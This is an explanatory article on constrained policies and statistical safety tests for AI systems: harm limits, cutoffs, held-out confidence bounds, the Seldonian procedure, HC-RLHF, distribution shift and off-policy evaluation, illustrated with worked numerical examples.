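# Testing constrained policies on held-out data and adjusting their thresholds during deployment

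## What is a constrained policy, and which of its thresholds can move?

A constrained policy is a decision rule that developers train to be as useful as possible while keeping some measure of harm below a stated limit. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. There, a policy is any rule that picks an action in each situation. The rule may involve chance, such as taking one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time in the same situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are responses. A recommender system that picks the next video and the controller of a robot arm are also policies.

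Each action gets a reward, which measures how useful it was, and a cost, which measures how harmful it was. Developers could combine the two by subtracting some multiple of the cost from the reward and training on the difference. But as Han (2026) observes in *Safety as a Budget*, developers find the multiple by repeatedly training and evaluating the model, and they end up with a balance of safety and helpfulness that nobody picked. Operators tend to state what they want as rates, such as assisting with at most a few percent of harmful requests and refusing at most a few percent of legitimate ones. With a constrained policy, developers start by setting the rate.

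### The constrained problem

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the standard formulation to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 on constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. For an agent that acts over many steps, reward and cost are sums over the whole episode. For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, each sum shrinks to a single term, and the problem that Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) set up in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* is, in essence:

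maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, r is the reward and c is the cost. E is the average over prompts and the policy's randomly sampled responses, and τ is the harm limit. In that system, r and c are models trained on human comparisons to score responses, so the constraint applies to harm as the cost model scores it.

The best policy under such a limit may have to randomise. Suppose a cautious policy never does harm and earns a reward of 60, while a freer one does harm 5% of the time and earns 90. If the limit is 2%, the freer policy exceeds it when used alone. Choosing the freer policy at random 40% of the time, and the cautious one otherwise, gives a harm rate of exactly 2% and an average reward of 72.

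An operator might allow its assistant to give harmful responses to at most 2% of a defined class of requests, such as all those that a written guideline marks as sensitive. Let the cost c be 1 if a reviewer following the guideline judges the response harmful, and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of responses judged harmful, so the constraint E[c] ≤ 0.02 expresses the 2% limit. A limit on a rate is usually written α, so here α = 0.02. An assistant that refuses every request would meet this limit, so the problem also needs a reward.

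In training, a nonnegative weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, enforces the limit, and the policy trains on r − λc. At regular intervals the algorithm measures the average cost, subtracts the limit, and adds a small multiple of the difference to λ, setting λ to zero if the result is negative. While the assistant's measured harm rate is 6%, four points above the limit, λ grows and increasingly penalizes harmful responses. Once the rate falls to 1%, λ shrinks and the policy can put more weight on being useful. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, a high λ at the end of training means that the policy gives up a lot of reward to keep cost down. Training thus sets a weight that developers would otherwise have had to guess, and λ is not used afterwards.

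But the average cost used to adjust λ is computed over training prompts, and meeting the limit there does not show that the policy meets it on new ones. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, warn that constraints satisfied on training data should be expected to be slightly violated on new data from the same source. A policy whose true harm rate is 2.5% has about an 18% chance of giving 20 or fewer harmful responses to 1,000 random prompts, and so appearing to meet a 2% limit. Training compares many versions of the policy on the same prompts and favours those that do well on them, including any that do well by luck. Cotter and colleagues propose setting the multiplier on a separate data set. The violation on new cases then depends mainly on the size of that set and the number of multipliers,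 which is small, rather than on the complexity of the whole model. They concede that some overfitting remains. Because the separate set has influenced the policy, it also cannot serve as held-out data for testing the policy later.

### What a harm limit can bound

The constraint above limits only the average cost. Suppose every response from one assistant has a cost of 1, while 98 in 100 responses from another have a cost of 0 and the other two have a cost of 50 each. Both assistants average 1. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) objects to limits on expected cost because rare catastrophes can disappear in the mean. A limit on the tail of the cost distribution avoids this problem. The common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a set fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 2%. At that level, the first assistant has a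 CVaR of 1 and the second has a CVaR of 50.

The strictest option is to limit every action. This can be unavoidable in robotics, since one excessive torque may ruin the hardware. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such limits with an external safety layer that overrides the policy. Limiting every action is hardly practical for language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a limit on the cost of every possible response, finds the problem hard to solve with neural networks, and follows earlier work in relaxing it to a limit on expected cost.

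A limit can also bound the probability of a harmful event, as the 2% limit does. Such a limit is easy to explain, and the events are easy to count, but it treats a mildly bad answer and a disastrous one alike.

Then there is harm to individuals compared with doing nothing. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average improves, so a policy that maximises the average treats everybody. Jin and Egami require instead that

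P(Y(π(X)) < Y(0)) ≤ α

where Y(0) is a person's outcome without treatment and Y(π(X)) is the outcome under whatever the policy π assigns to someone with characteristics X. Over m people, the expected number whom the policy leaves worse off is then at most mα.

No one observes the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. The data are consistent with any harmed share from 0 to 50%, so *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) puts its limit on the worst case. This individual-level definition of harm is disputed. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) contrasts it with a definition that compares average outcomes with those under the existing standard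 of care. If that standard is no treatment, the 60/40 intervention is harmless under the average-based definition but harmful under the individual one.

Every limit needs a denominator. *CORA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a phone's screen, describes a 1% budget as the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but its formula averages over all proposed actions, including those its filter stops. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) bounds the chance that a filter accepts an action, given that the action is unsafe. These rates can differ widely. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 500 of them unsafe, and the filter stops 2,000, including 400 of the unsafe ones, then 100 unsafe actions go ahead. That is 1% of the proposed actions, 1.25% of the executed ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. For the assistant, the denominator is every request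 in the defined class, including those it refuses.

### Three numbers called "threshold"

The word "threshold" causes much confusion in this field because it has several meanings. The paper by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues alone uses it for the accepted probability of returning an unsafe model (in the abstract), the limit τ on average cost (in the algorithm), and the cost-model score beyond which a response counts as harmful (in a figure caption).

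The harm limit states how much harm is acceptable. It is a judgement about values, and no data set contains it.

The cutoff is a value on some score. Suppose the assistant has a safety filter, a second model that rates each draft response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and blocks any rated above 0.7. The 0.7 has no fixed relation to the 2%, so someone has to measure how many harmful responses get through at that cutoff.

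The error probability δ is a setting of the safety test, the check on held-out data that a policy must pass before release. With δ = 0.05, a policy whose true harm rate is above 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing because of a lucky sample of test cases. δ is not the share of responses that are harmful. Lowering δ on the same data makes the test harder to pass but doesn't change the 2% limit.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) separates the three numbers. Its monitor raises an alarm when a verifier's score falls below a cutoff λ, the operator sets a tolerated risk ε, and δ is the share of calibration samples for which the true risk may exceed ε. In the main text, ε limits the risk of false alarms rather than harm, but the same structure applies to a harm limit. Raising the cutoff makes this monitor stricter because a high score means *safe*, whereas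 it would make the assistant's filter laxer, since there a high score means harmful.

Symbols are no guide either, as the last column of this table shows.

| Number | Usual symbol | In the example | What moves it | Other symbols in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm limit | α (rate), τ (average cost) | 2% of requests in the class | A decision about acceptable harm | ε in Han; d in Kushwaha and colleagues |
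| Cutoff | none | Block scores above 0.7 | A calculation from data | τ in *CORA*; λ in Schirmer and colleagues |
| Error probability | δ | 5% | A choice made before the test | none in these works |

### Moving the cutoff while the limit stays

Suppose that in March, with the cutoff at 0.7, the assistant gives harmful responses to 170 of 10,000 requests in the class, or 1.7%. In June, with the same model, filter and cutoff, it gives harmful responses to 310 of 10,000, or 3.1%. The operator lowers the cutoff to 0.6, so the filter blocks more responses and the count falls to 180, or 1.8%. The limit stayed at 2% throughout, but meeting it in June required a lower cutoff, which also blocks more harmless responses.

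In June, the operator could instead have left the filter alone and declared 3.5% acceptable. A change log might record either this or lowering the cutoff as "threshold adjusted", but only lowering the cutoff keeps the original limit under the new conditions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on language models that call software tools, keeps the target at 2% of violations and compares a frozen cutoff with one recalculated as conditions change. A rule can also move the cutoff automatically while the system runs, after each case whose outcome becomes known.

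How well a cutoff works depends on how well the filter's scores separate harmful responses from harmless ones. If both get similar scores, the only cutoff that keeps harm below 2% may block nearly everything.

### Training, calibration and test data

Measuring the true harm rate requires labelled cases that the policy has not already adapted to, so developers split their data into three sets. They train the policy on the training set, choose the cutoff using a labelled calibration set held out from training, and evaluate the finished system, including the cutoff, on the test set. With 20,000 labelled requests, the assistant's developers might use 14,000 for training and 3,000 each for calibration and testing.

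Keeping the two sets of data separate matters more than their proportions. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on algorithms that must respect a limit with a chosen probability, splits the data into "candidate data" and "safety data". The guarantee holds however the candidate policy is computed, provided that the safety data play no part in computing it. Cutoffs need the same care. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language models that screen emails for phishing, points out that a cutoff tuned on a validation set can overfit that set and miss its target error rate in deployment.

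A random split can also leak information, because steps from the same phone session resemble each other. If some land in training and others in calibration, the calibration cases are no longer really new. *CORA* therefore keeps whole sessions together where the data allow it.

### Exchangeability and distribution shift

Results on held-out data apply to future cases only if the two sets of cases are suitably alike. The usual assumption is that they are exchangeable, which *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same however the calibration and new cases are shuffled together. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that exchangeability is broader than independence. For example, if a coin of unknown bias is picked from a bag and tossed ten times, the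 tosses are not independent, because early heads suggest that the coin favours heads. They are still exchangeable, because every ordering of the same results is equally probable.

Exchangeability is a useful assumption because it makes ranks predictable. If 99 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable, the new score has a 1% chance of being the highest (ignoring ties), whatever the distribution of the scores. This requires the developers to have fixed the scoring rule before they saw the calibration cases, a condition that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* states explicitly.

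Shuffling a log of requests and splitting it in two makes the halves exchangeable with each other, but it does not make either half exchangeable with next month's requests. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers tested a policy and those it handles in use. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes no such shift. They note that one can arise when harmful prompts that were rare become common, or when users rephrase their requests to escape detection.

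This is enough to explain the assistant's harm rate in June. Suppose that in March 95% of requests were easy, with a harm rate of 1%, and 5% were hard, with a harm rate of 15%, for an overall rate of 1.7%. If the share of hard requests rises to 15%, the overall rate rises to 3.1%, even though the assistant treats each kind of request as before.

A change like this, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same, is a *covariate shift*. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. An influx of young adults does little damage, because the training data cover them well and their risk is easy to predict, but a much older population than the model has seen is a serious problem. In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and label changes. For example, if a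 new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the same age now carries a different risk. The assistant would face a concept shift if reviewers correctly marked advice on mixing two cleaning products harmless in March, and a manufacturer then changed the formula of one of them in a way that made the advice harmful. Reweighting the March data cannot fix this, because the March labels are now wrong.

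## How does a held-out test show that a policy stays within its harm limit?

Assume for now that there is no distribution shift. A policy that exceeds its harm limit can still appear to meet it on a lucky sample of test cases. A safety test accounts for this by comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the test data that falls below the true harm rate with probability at most δ.

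### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a training procedure around such a test. They called it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Choose one policy, the candidate, using only the candidate data.
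3. Run the candidate on the safety data and compute an upper confidence bound U on its average cost.
4. If U is at or below the limit τ, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The most useful policy will often fail the test in step 4, so in step 2 developers choose the most useful policy that they predict will pass. They compute the average and spread of the costs on the candidate data, then calculate what the bound would be with as many cases as the safety data contain. The UMass tutorial warns that these predictions are too optimistic when usefulness and safety conflict, probably because the candidate has overfitted the candidate data. Its remedy, which it calls a "hack", is to double the margin between the average and the bound during selection. A poor prediction makes "No Solution Found" more frequent but cannot make the test in step 4 more lenient.

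"No Solution Found" can mean that no policy meets the limit, or that there is too little data to confirm that one does. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, gives an example with synthetic house prices, where predictions had to be about equally accurate in two zip codes. The software returned no model until it had roughly 1,000 data points. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model, which was more accurate overall but always broke the fairness requirement.

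"No Solution Found" counts as safe under the guarantee by definition, so a procedure that always returned it would satisfy the guarantee and be useless. Operators also need something to run when no candidate passes. Thomas and colleagues have in mind cases where a policy is already in place and can stay there, and they concede that the approach may not suit applications without one. If the assistant's operator responds to "No Solution Found" by going back to an older model, that model may itself exceed 2%, and the procedure doesn't check it.

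One of their experiments concerned insulin doses before meals for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A new dosing policy was not allowed to make low blood sugar more prevalent than the existing policy did. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did so, even though its reward already penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. (The data came from the old dosing policy, so the team had to reweight them to estimate the effects of a new one.)

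### Why an unsafe policy rarely passes

Let C be the true average harm of any candidate policy fixed before anyone draws the safety data. The bound U is less than C with probability at most δ.

If C ≤ τ, returning the candidate is not an error. If C > τ, the procedure returns the candidate only when U ≤ τ, and then U ≤ τ < C, so the bound has fallen below the true cost. Therefore

P(the candidate is returned and C > τ) ≤ P(U < C) ≤ δ

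This holds for every candidate that step 2 might produce, so it also holds on average over all of them.

The proof holds however the developers trained the policy, as long as they fixed it before using the safety data. Thomas and colleagues show that if developers instead computed a bound for every possible policy on the same data and picked the most useful one that passed, the probability of choosing an unsafe policy could be as high as δ times the number of policies.

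Setting δ = 0.05 means that if developers repeated the procedure on many fresh data sets, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unsafe policy. It doesn't mean that a policy that passes has a 95% probability of being safe, because the share of unsafe policies among those that pass can be much higher than 5%. For example, if a team submits 100 candidates that all slightly exceed the limit, each with its own fresh safety data, up to about five will pass, and all of those will be unsafe.

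### Three ways to compute the bound

All three bounds below assume that the n test costs are independent draws from the same distribution.

**Student's t.** The bound is

U = c̄ + t · s/√n

where c̄ is the average cost on the safety data, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000). It is exact if the average cost is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem this is approximately true in large samples, but how large a sample has to be depends on the costs. For this reason Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on the t bound "quasi-Seldonian". They defend its use on the ground that stricter bounds can demand impractical amounts of data, and they note that high-risk medical research relies on it too.

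**Hoeffding's inequality.** If every cost lies between a and b, then

U = c̄ + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This bound is valid for any distribution on that range, including the worst case, so it is wide and does not narrow when the observed harm barely varies.

The **exact binomial bound**, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, applies when every cost is 0 or 1. If k of the n responses are harmful, U is the harm rate at which k or fewer harmful responses would occur with probability exactly δ. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

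On 1,000 test responses with δ = 0.05, the bounds differ a lot:

| Bound | Assumption about the costs | 12 of 1,000 harmful | 0 of 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | Their average is normally distributed | 1.77% | 0% |
| Hoeffding | They lie in a known range (here 0 to 1) | 5.07% | 3.87% |
| Exact binomial | Each is 0 or 1 | 1.94% | 0.30% |

Hoeffding's inequality is no use here, because its bound is above 2% even when no response is harmful. The t bound is a little too low. It passes an assistant with 13 harmful responses, and an assistant with a true harm rate of 2% gives 13 or fewer about 6.4% of the time, so the error probability is above the promised 5%. Worse, when all the observed costs are zero, as in the last column, their standard deviation is also zero, and the t bound is exactly 0% however few responses there are. An assistant would therefore pass any limit after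 50 harmless responses in a row, and one with a true harm rate of 2.5% produces such a run 28% of the time. Developers who count harmful responses should use the exact bound.

Developers also need to take care that the test responses are independent. If they sample ten responses to each of 100 prompts, the ten responses to a prompt will often be all harmful or all harmless. In the extreme case, the 1,000 responses provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. With no harmful responses among 100, the exact bound is 2.95%, so the policy fails the test. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of language models' unsupported claims about their use of tools, generated two responses from each prompt template. It notes that the two are not independent and, where this matters, also gives results that count each template once. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*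 (2026) groups repeated prompts in its moderation data before splitting them into pools, much as *CORA* keeps whole phone sessions together.

The sampling settings are also part of the tested policy. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sampled a model at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are) and found no harmful responses at one temperature and four at the other. If the assistant passes at one temperature, its operator cannot rely on that result after raising the temperature.

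### What 1,000 responses can show about a 2% limit

With 1,000 independent responses and δ = 0.05, the assistant passes if at most 12 are harmful. An assistant with a true harm rate of exactly 2% would give 12 or fewer harmful responses about 3.8% of the time and 13 or fewer about 6.4% of the time, so allowing 13 would exceed δ. The assistant therefore needs an observed rate of at most 1.2% to show that its true rate is within 2%.

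This makes the test hard on policies that meet the limit narrowly. In March, the assistant's harm rate was about 1.7%. If that was its true rate, it would pass a test of this size only 13% of the time. More data help:

| Test responses | Most that may be harmful | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 13% |
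| 3,000 | 47 | over 99% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 176 | over 99% | 70% |

The assistant would pass this test with its March results, when it gave 170 harmful responses in 10,000. It would fail with its June results, when it gave 180 after the operator lowered the cutoff to 0.6, because the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses would be 2.03%, which is over the limit. The operator would have to lower the cutoff further or collect more data.

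A failed test also does not show that a policy exceeds its limit. To show that with the same 5% error probability, the developers would need a *lower* confidence bound above 2%, which takes at least 29 harmful responses in 1,000. With 13 to 28 harmful responses, the test shows neither that the policy stays within the limit nor that it exceeds it. The operator may still refuse to release the assistant, but it would be wrong to report that the assistant broke the limit.

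### Very low limits

When none of the n responses is harmful, the exact bound has a simple form. A policy with harm rate p gives n harmless responses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

If none of the n test responses is harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. With no harmful responses in 1,000, the bound is about 0.3%. Demonstrating a limit of 2% takes at least 149 responses, even if all of them are harmless.

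A 2% limit might suit mildly bad advice, but an operator may want a limit of one in 100,000 for something like working instructions for a weapon. To pass at that limit, a policy would need to give about 300,000 independent responses with none harmful, or about 474,000 with one harmful. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15 billion responses, all harmless.

A policy that meets the limit could also fail by chance. With a true harm rate of one in 200,000, half the limit, it would produce 300,000 responses with no harmful ones only 22% of the time. Reviewing 300,000 responses at one minute each also takes 5,000 hours. If reviewers mark even one in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful, they will produce about 30 false alarms, and the policy will fail whatever its true harm rate. A random held-out test of ordinary size therefore cannot support a claim about very rare harms.

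### HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian procedure to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback), builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons for harmlessness. It then trains the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero. Safe RLHF has no held-out safety test, so it gives no guarantee that the finished model meets the limit.

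HC-RLHF adds the test, and it also makes the constraint during training deliberately pessimistic, so that the candidate is likely to pass. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit:

c̄ + K · s ≤ τ, where K = 4 · t₁/√B + 2 · t₂/√n

B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of safety prompts, and t₁ and t₂ are the t quantiles for samples of those sizes. The settings 4 and 2 worked well in the team's experiments. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint, as it would the ordinary one.

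The experiments used δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety prompts and 32 responses on each of four GPUs. K is then about 0.97 if B is 32, or about 0.5 if B counts the responses on all four GPUs, so training targets an average cost roughly 0.5 to 1 standard deviations below the limit. The safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that meets the training target should pass easily.

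Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B). To measure how often the procedure returns an unsafe model, they ran it 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and resampled training sets of 1,000 examples. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit when checked on a large held-out set.

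This is weaker evidence than it may seem. With no failures in 30 trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, only just below the 10% that δ allows. That bound also assumes the trials are independent, although the training sets were resampled from the same data. In addition, no candidate was unsafe, so the procedure would have returned the same 30 models without the safety test. A better check would run the test on candidates that slightly exceed the limit and count how many pass.

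A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B at five limits, using 72,000 training samples and 4,000 for the safety test. The limits cap a harm score, so the more negative limits are stricter.

| Limit τ | Safe RLHF within the limit? | HC-RLHF within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | Yes | Yes |
| −7 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 | No | Yes |
| −12 | No | Yes |

The team ran one trial per limit and acknowledges that a single trial cannot establish a failure rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the safety test, because HC-RLHF's training target was well below each limit, while Safe RLHF's was the limit itself. Safe RLHF with the same extra margin might have done as well at −9 and −12.

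The paper's pseudocode needs a correction for limits other than zero. The text defines the tested quantity as the average cost minus the limit τ, and a model passes if the upper bound on this difference is at most zero. The pseudocode leaves out the subtraction and compares the bound on the raw cost with zero, which is the same test only when τ = 0. With τ = −9, a model whose average cost is −5 would pass the test as printed, even though it exceeds the limit by 4. Subtracting τ from every cost before computing the bound, or comparing the bound on the raw cost with τ, fixes the error.

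The theorem behind HC-RLHF assumes normally distributed estimates because the test uses the t bound. This makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 definition. Thomas and colleagues had advised against assuming normality to make such a method fully Seldonian. With 4,000 prompts, the approximation may well be good. An appendix derives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires known bounds on the costs.

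A more serious limitation is that the same cost model supplies the costs during training, in the safety test and in the held-out check of the 30 trials, so harm that it misses goes uncounted at every stage. Its zero point is also uncertain, because Chittepu and colleagues trained it only to predict which of two responses people would find more harmful. The training loss depends on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but could turn a pass at τ = 0 into a failure. Safe RLHF adds terms to the loss that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

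The team also used another judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to compare responses from the two methods. On 100 unseen prompts with Llama 3.2-3B, it rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. For helpfulness, the split was 55 to 30. The harmlessness result is suggestive at best, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good. These comparisons also don't measure how often either method produces harmful responses.

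### Testing larger models

No one appears to have published a full Seldonian run, with training followed by a safety test, on a language model much larger than these. Model size should not weaken the test, because the guarantee depends on the number of independent labelled responses. 1,000 responses from a trillion-parameter model support the same bound as 1,000 from a small one. But a larger model needs more compute to generate the responses and, above all, to train a new candidate after a failure.

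*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* later applied the statistical part of the method to a language model that filters inputs by deciding whether each one is an attack. The paper searches for a good prompt for the filter on a training set, certifies the prompt on separate data and evaluates it on a third set. The exact binomial bound applies to the share of attacks that the filter misses, so only malicious examples count towards n. If a certification set holds 3,000 examples and 300 are attacks, n is 300.

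*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that a third party has trained. An operator who rents a large model can run the safety test on it, but if the model fails, the operator cannot retrain it and has no policy to deploy. The paper's method instead rejects some of the model's outputs, which can make an unsafe model usable. But its guarantee is on expected risk, whereas a Seldonian test gives a high-probability bound for the policy it returns.

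### Dividing the data between training and testing

Developers cannot train on the examples they keep for the safety test, and there is no agreed way to divide the data. Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data to choose a linear regression and 80% to test it. UMass' *Safety Test*, which implements the test in code, keeps 60% for testing and calls the choice arbitrary. In the comparison at five limits, HC-RLHF kept about 5%. *SNPL* (2025), a method for learning safe policies from logged data, includes a data-splitting baseline that takes the fraction as given.

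The number of test cases matters more than these percentages. With the same observed costs, 4,000 safety prompts give the same bound whether the developers trained on 1,000 examples or on 72,000. It therefore makes sense to choose the number of test cases based on the harm limit. The developers estimate the policy's harm rate, decide how large a chance they can accept that a policy within the limit fails the test by bad luck, and calculate how many test cases they need. If they expect a rate of 1% under a 2% limit, the 3,000 test requests that the assistant's developers set aside are ample. If they expect 1.7%, even 10,000 are hardly enough, and they may do better to work on a safer policy. Thomas and colleagues suggest a more flexible scheme as an open problem, in which developers move examples one at a time from the safety data to the candidate data and must decide when to stop.

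Reusing data to get around this trade-off tends not to help. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies systems that answer only when they are reliable enough, tested this at an earlier stage, when the system chooses among candidates. Its planner normally builds the candidates on half of the planning data and compares them on the other half. Comparing them on all of the planning data did not help, because candidates look better than they are on the data used to build them. The median change in the share of cases the system could serve was zero, and the average change was slightly negative.

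Developers can, however, test several candidates on the same safety data if they account for the number of tests in advance. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on clinical decisions, fixes a list of candidate policies before anyone looks at the safety outcomes and divides the error probability equally among all the tests. The developers may then choose any policy that passes. With ten candidates for the assistant and one test each, every test gets δ = 0.005, and a candidate may give at most 9 harmful responses in 1,000 to pass, instead of 12. The limit is modestly stricter, and the developers get ten chances to pass. The guarantee covers only the ten candidates on the list, so an eleventh that the developers add after seeing the others fail would need a new argument or fresh data.

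## Can a policy be tested on data that another policy produced?

So far, the developers could run the candidate policy on held-out cases and review what it did. This is easy with a language model, because a harmful response hurts nobody if only a reviewer reads it. But a hospital can't directly see the effects of a new insulin-dosing rule without giving patients the doses, before the test has established whether that is safe. A company that wants to change which customers get text messages could run a trial, but running one for each of several thousand candidate rules would be impractical. The hospital and the company do have records of an older policy, which show the situations in which it was used, the actions it took and what happened afterwards. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy would do.

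### Importance weighting

A simple average over the records gives the old policy's harm rate. Suppose the old policy chose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and A does harm in 1% of cases and B in 4%. In 10,000 records, the 9,000 uses of A lead to about 90 harmful outcomes and the 1,000 uses of B to about 40, so the logged harm rate is about 1.3%. A new policy that chooses each action half the time has a harm rate of 2.5%. If the limit were 2%, an operator who relied on the logged rate would release the new policy even though it exceeds the limit.

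The remedy is to count each record according to how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the same action. The factor is called an importance weight:

w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation x. In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The 90 harmful outcomes under A count as 50 and the 40 under B count as 200, so the weighted total is 250 harmful outcomes in 10,000, or 2.5%.

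This works because the old policy's probabilities cancel. If c(x, a) is the average cost of action a in situation x, then

E_old[w · c] = Σ π_old(a | x) · [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] · c(x, a) = Σ π_new(a | x) · c(x, a) = E_new[c]

where the sums run over the actions. With only two actions, one could just as well estimate each harm rate separately and average them. Weighting gives the same answer when there are far too many combinations of situation and action for that.

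The calculation assumes no distribution shift apart from the change of policy. It also requires the old policy's probabilities. Software can log these, but a doctor's records don't include the probability that she would have chosen another drug, so analysts have to estimate it. If doctors gave drug B mainly to sicker patients, and the records don't show who was sicker, B will look more harmful than it is, and weights computed from those records cannot correct this.

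Weighted records also give a less precise estimate than the same number of direct tests. In the example, the estimate depends mostly on 40 harmful outcomes that each count five times, so a few more or fewer of them would change it a lot. About 2,400 direct tests of the new policy would give the same precision as the 10,000 records. The exact binomial bound no longer applies, because a weighted cost can be 0, 0.556 or 5. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but its margin grows from 1.2 percentage points to 6.1 because the costs now range from 0 to 5. The t bound puts the new policy's harm rate at up to 3.0%, and the policy correctly fails the safety test.

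### Long episodes

When a policy takes several actions in a row, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose an episode consists of ten choices between A and B, with the same probabilities as before. An episode with ten As has a weight of about 0.003, one with five of each has a weight of 165, and one with ten Bs has a weight of nearly 10 million.

Under the new policy, 62% of episodes would contain at least five Bs, compared with only about one in 600 under the old policy. A log of 1,000 episodes from the old policy would therefore include one or two such episodes, and these would provide nearly all the evidence about how the new policy usually behaves.

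The weighted average is still correct on average over many data sets, but it is somewhat too low on most of them and far too high on a few. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that such heavy upper tails often make the t-test overly cautious when it is used to compute a lower bound on reward. For an upper bound on cost, the same skew is dangerous, because a typical sample contains too few of the heavily weighted harmful episodes and the bound is therefore too low.

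### Actions the old policy never took

If the old policy never took an action, weighting cannot correct for the missing records. Suppose the new policy chooses A 80% of the time, B 10% of the time and a new action C 10% of the time. The weighted estimate of its harm rate is 1.2% however often C causes harm, because the data contain no records of C. The true rate could be anything from 1.2% to 11.2%.

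Off-policy evaluation therefore requires overlap: the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, in every situation where it might take it. *SNPL* assumes more, namely that every action had at least some fixed minimum probability in every situation. This also caps the weights. If the minimum is 10%, no single-step weight can exceed 10. An old policy that always did the same thing in the same situation offers no overlap with a policy that would do anything else there, however long the records are. (A filter that blocks responses creates a similar gap, since nobody learns what harm they would have done.)

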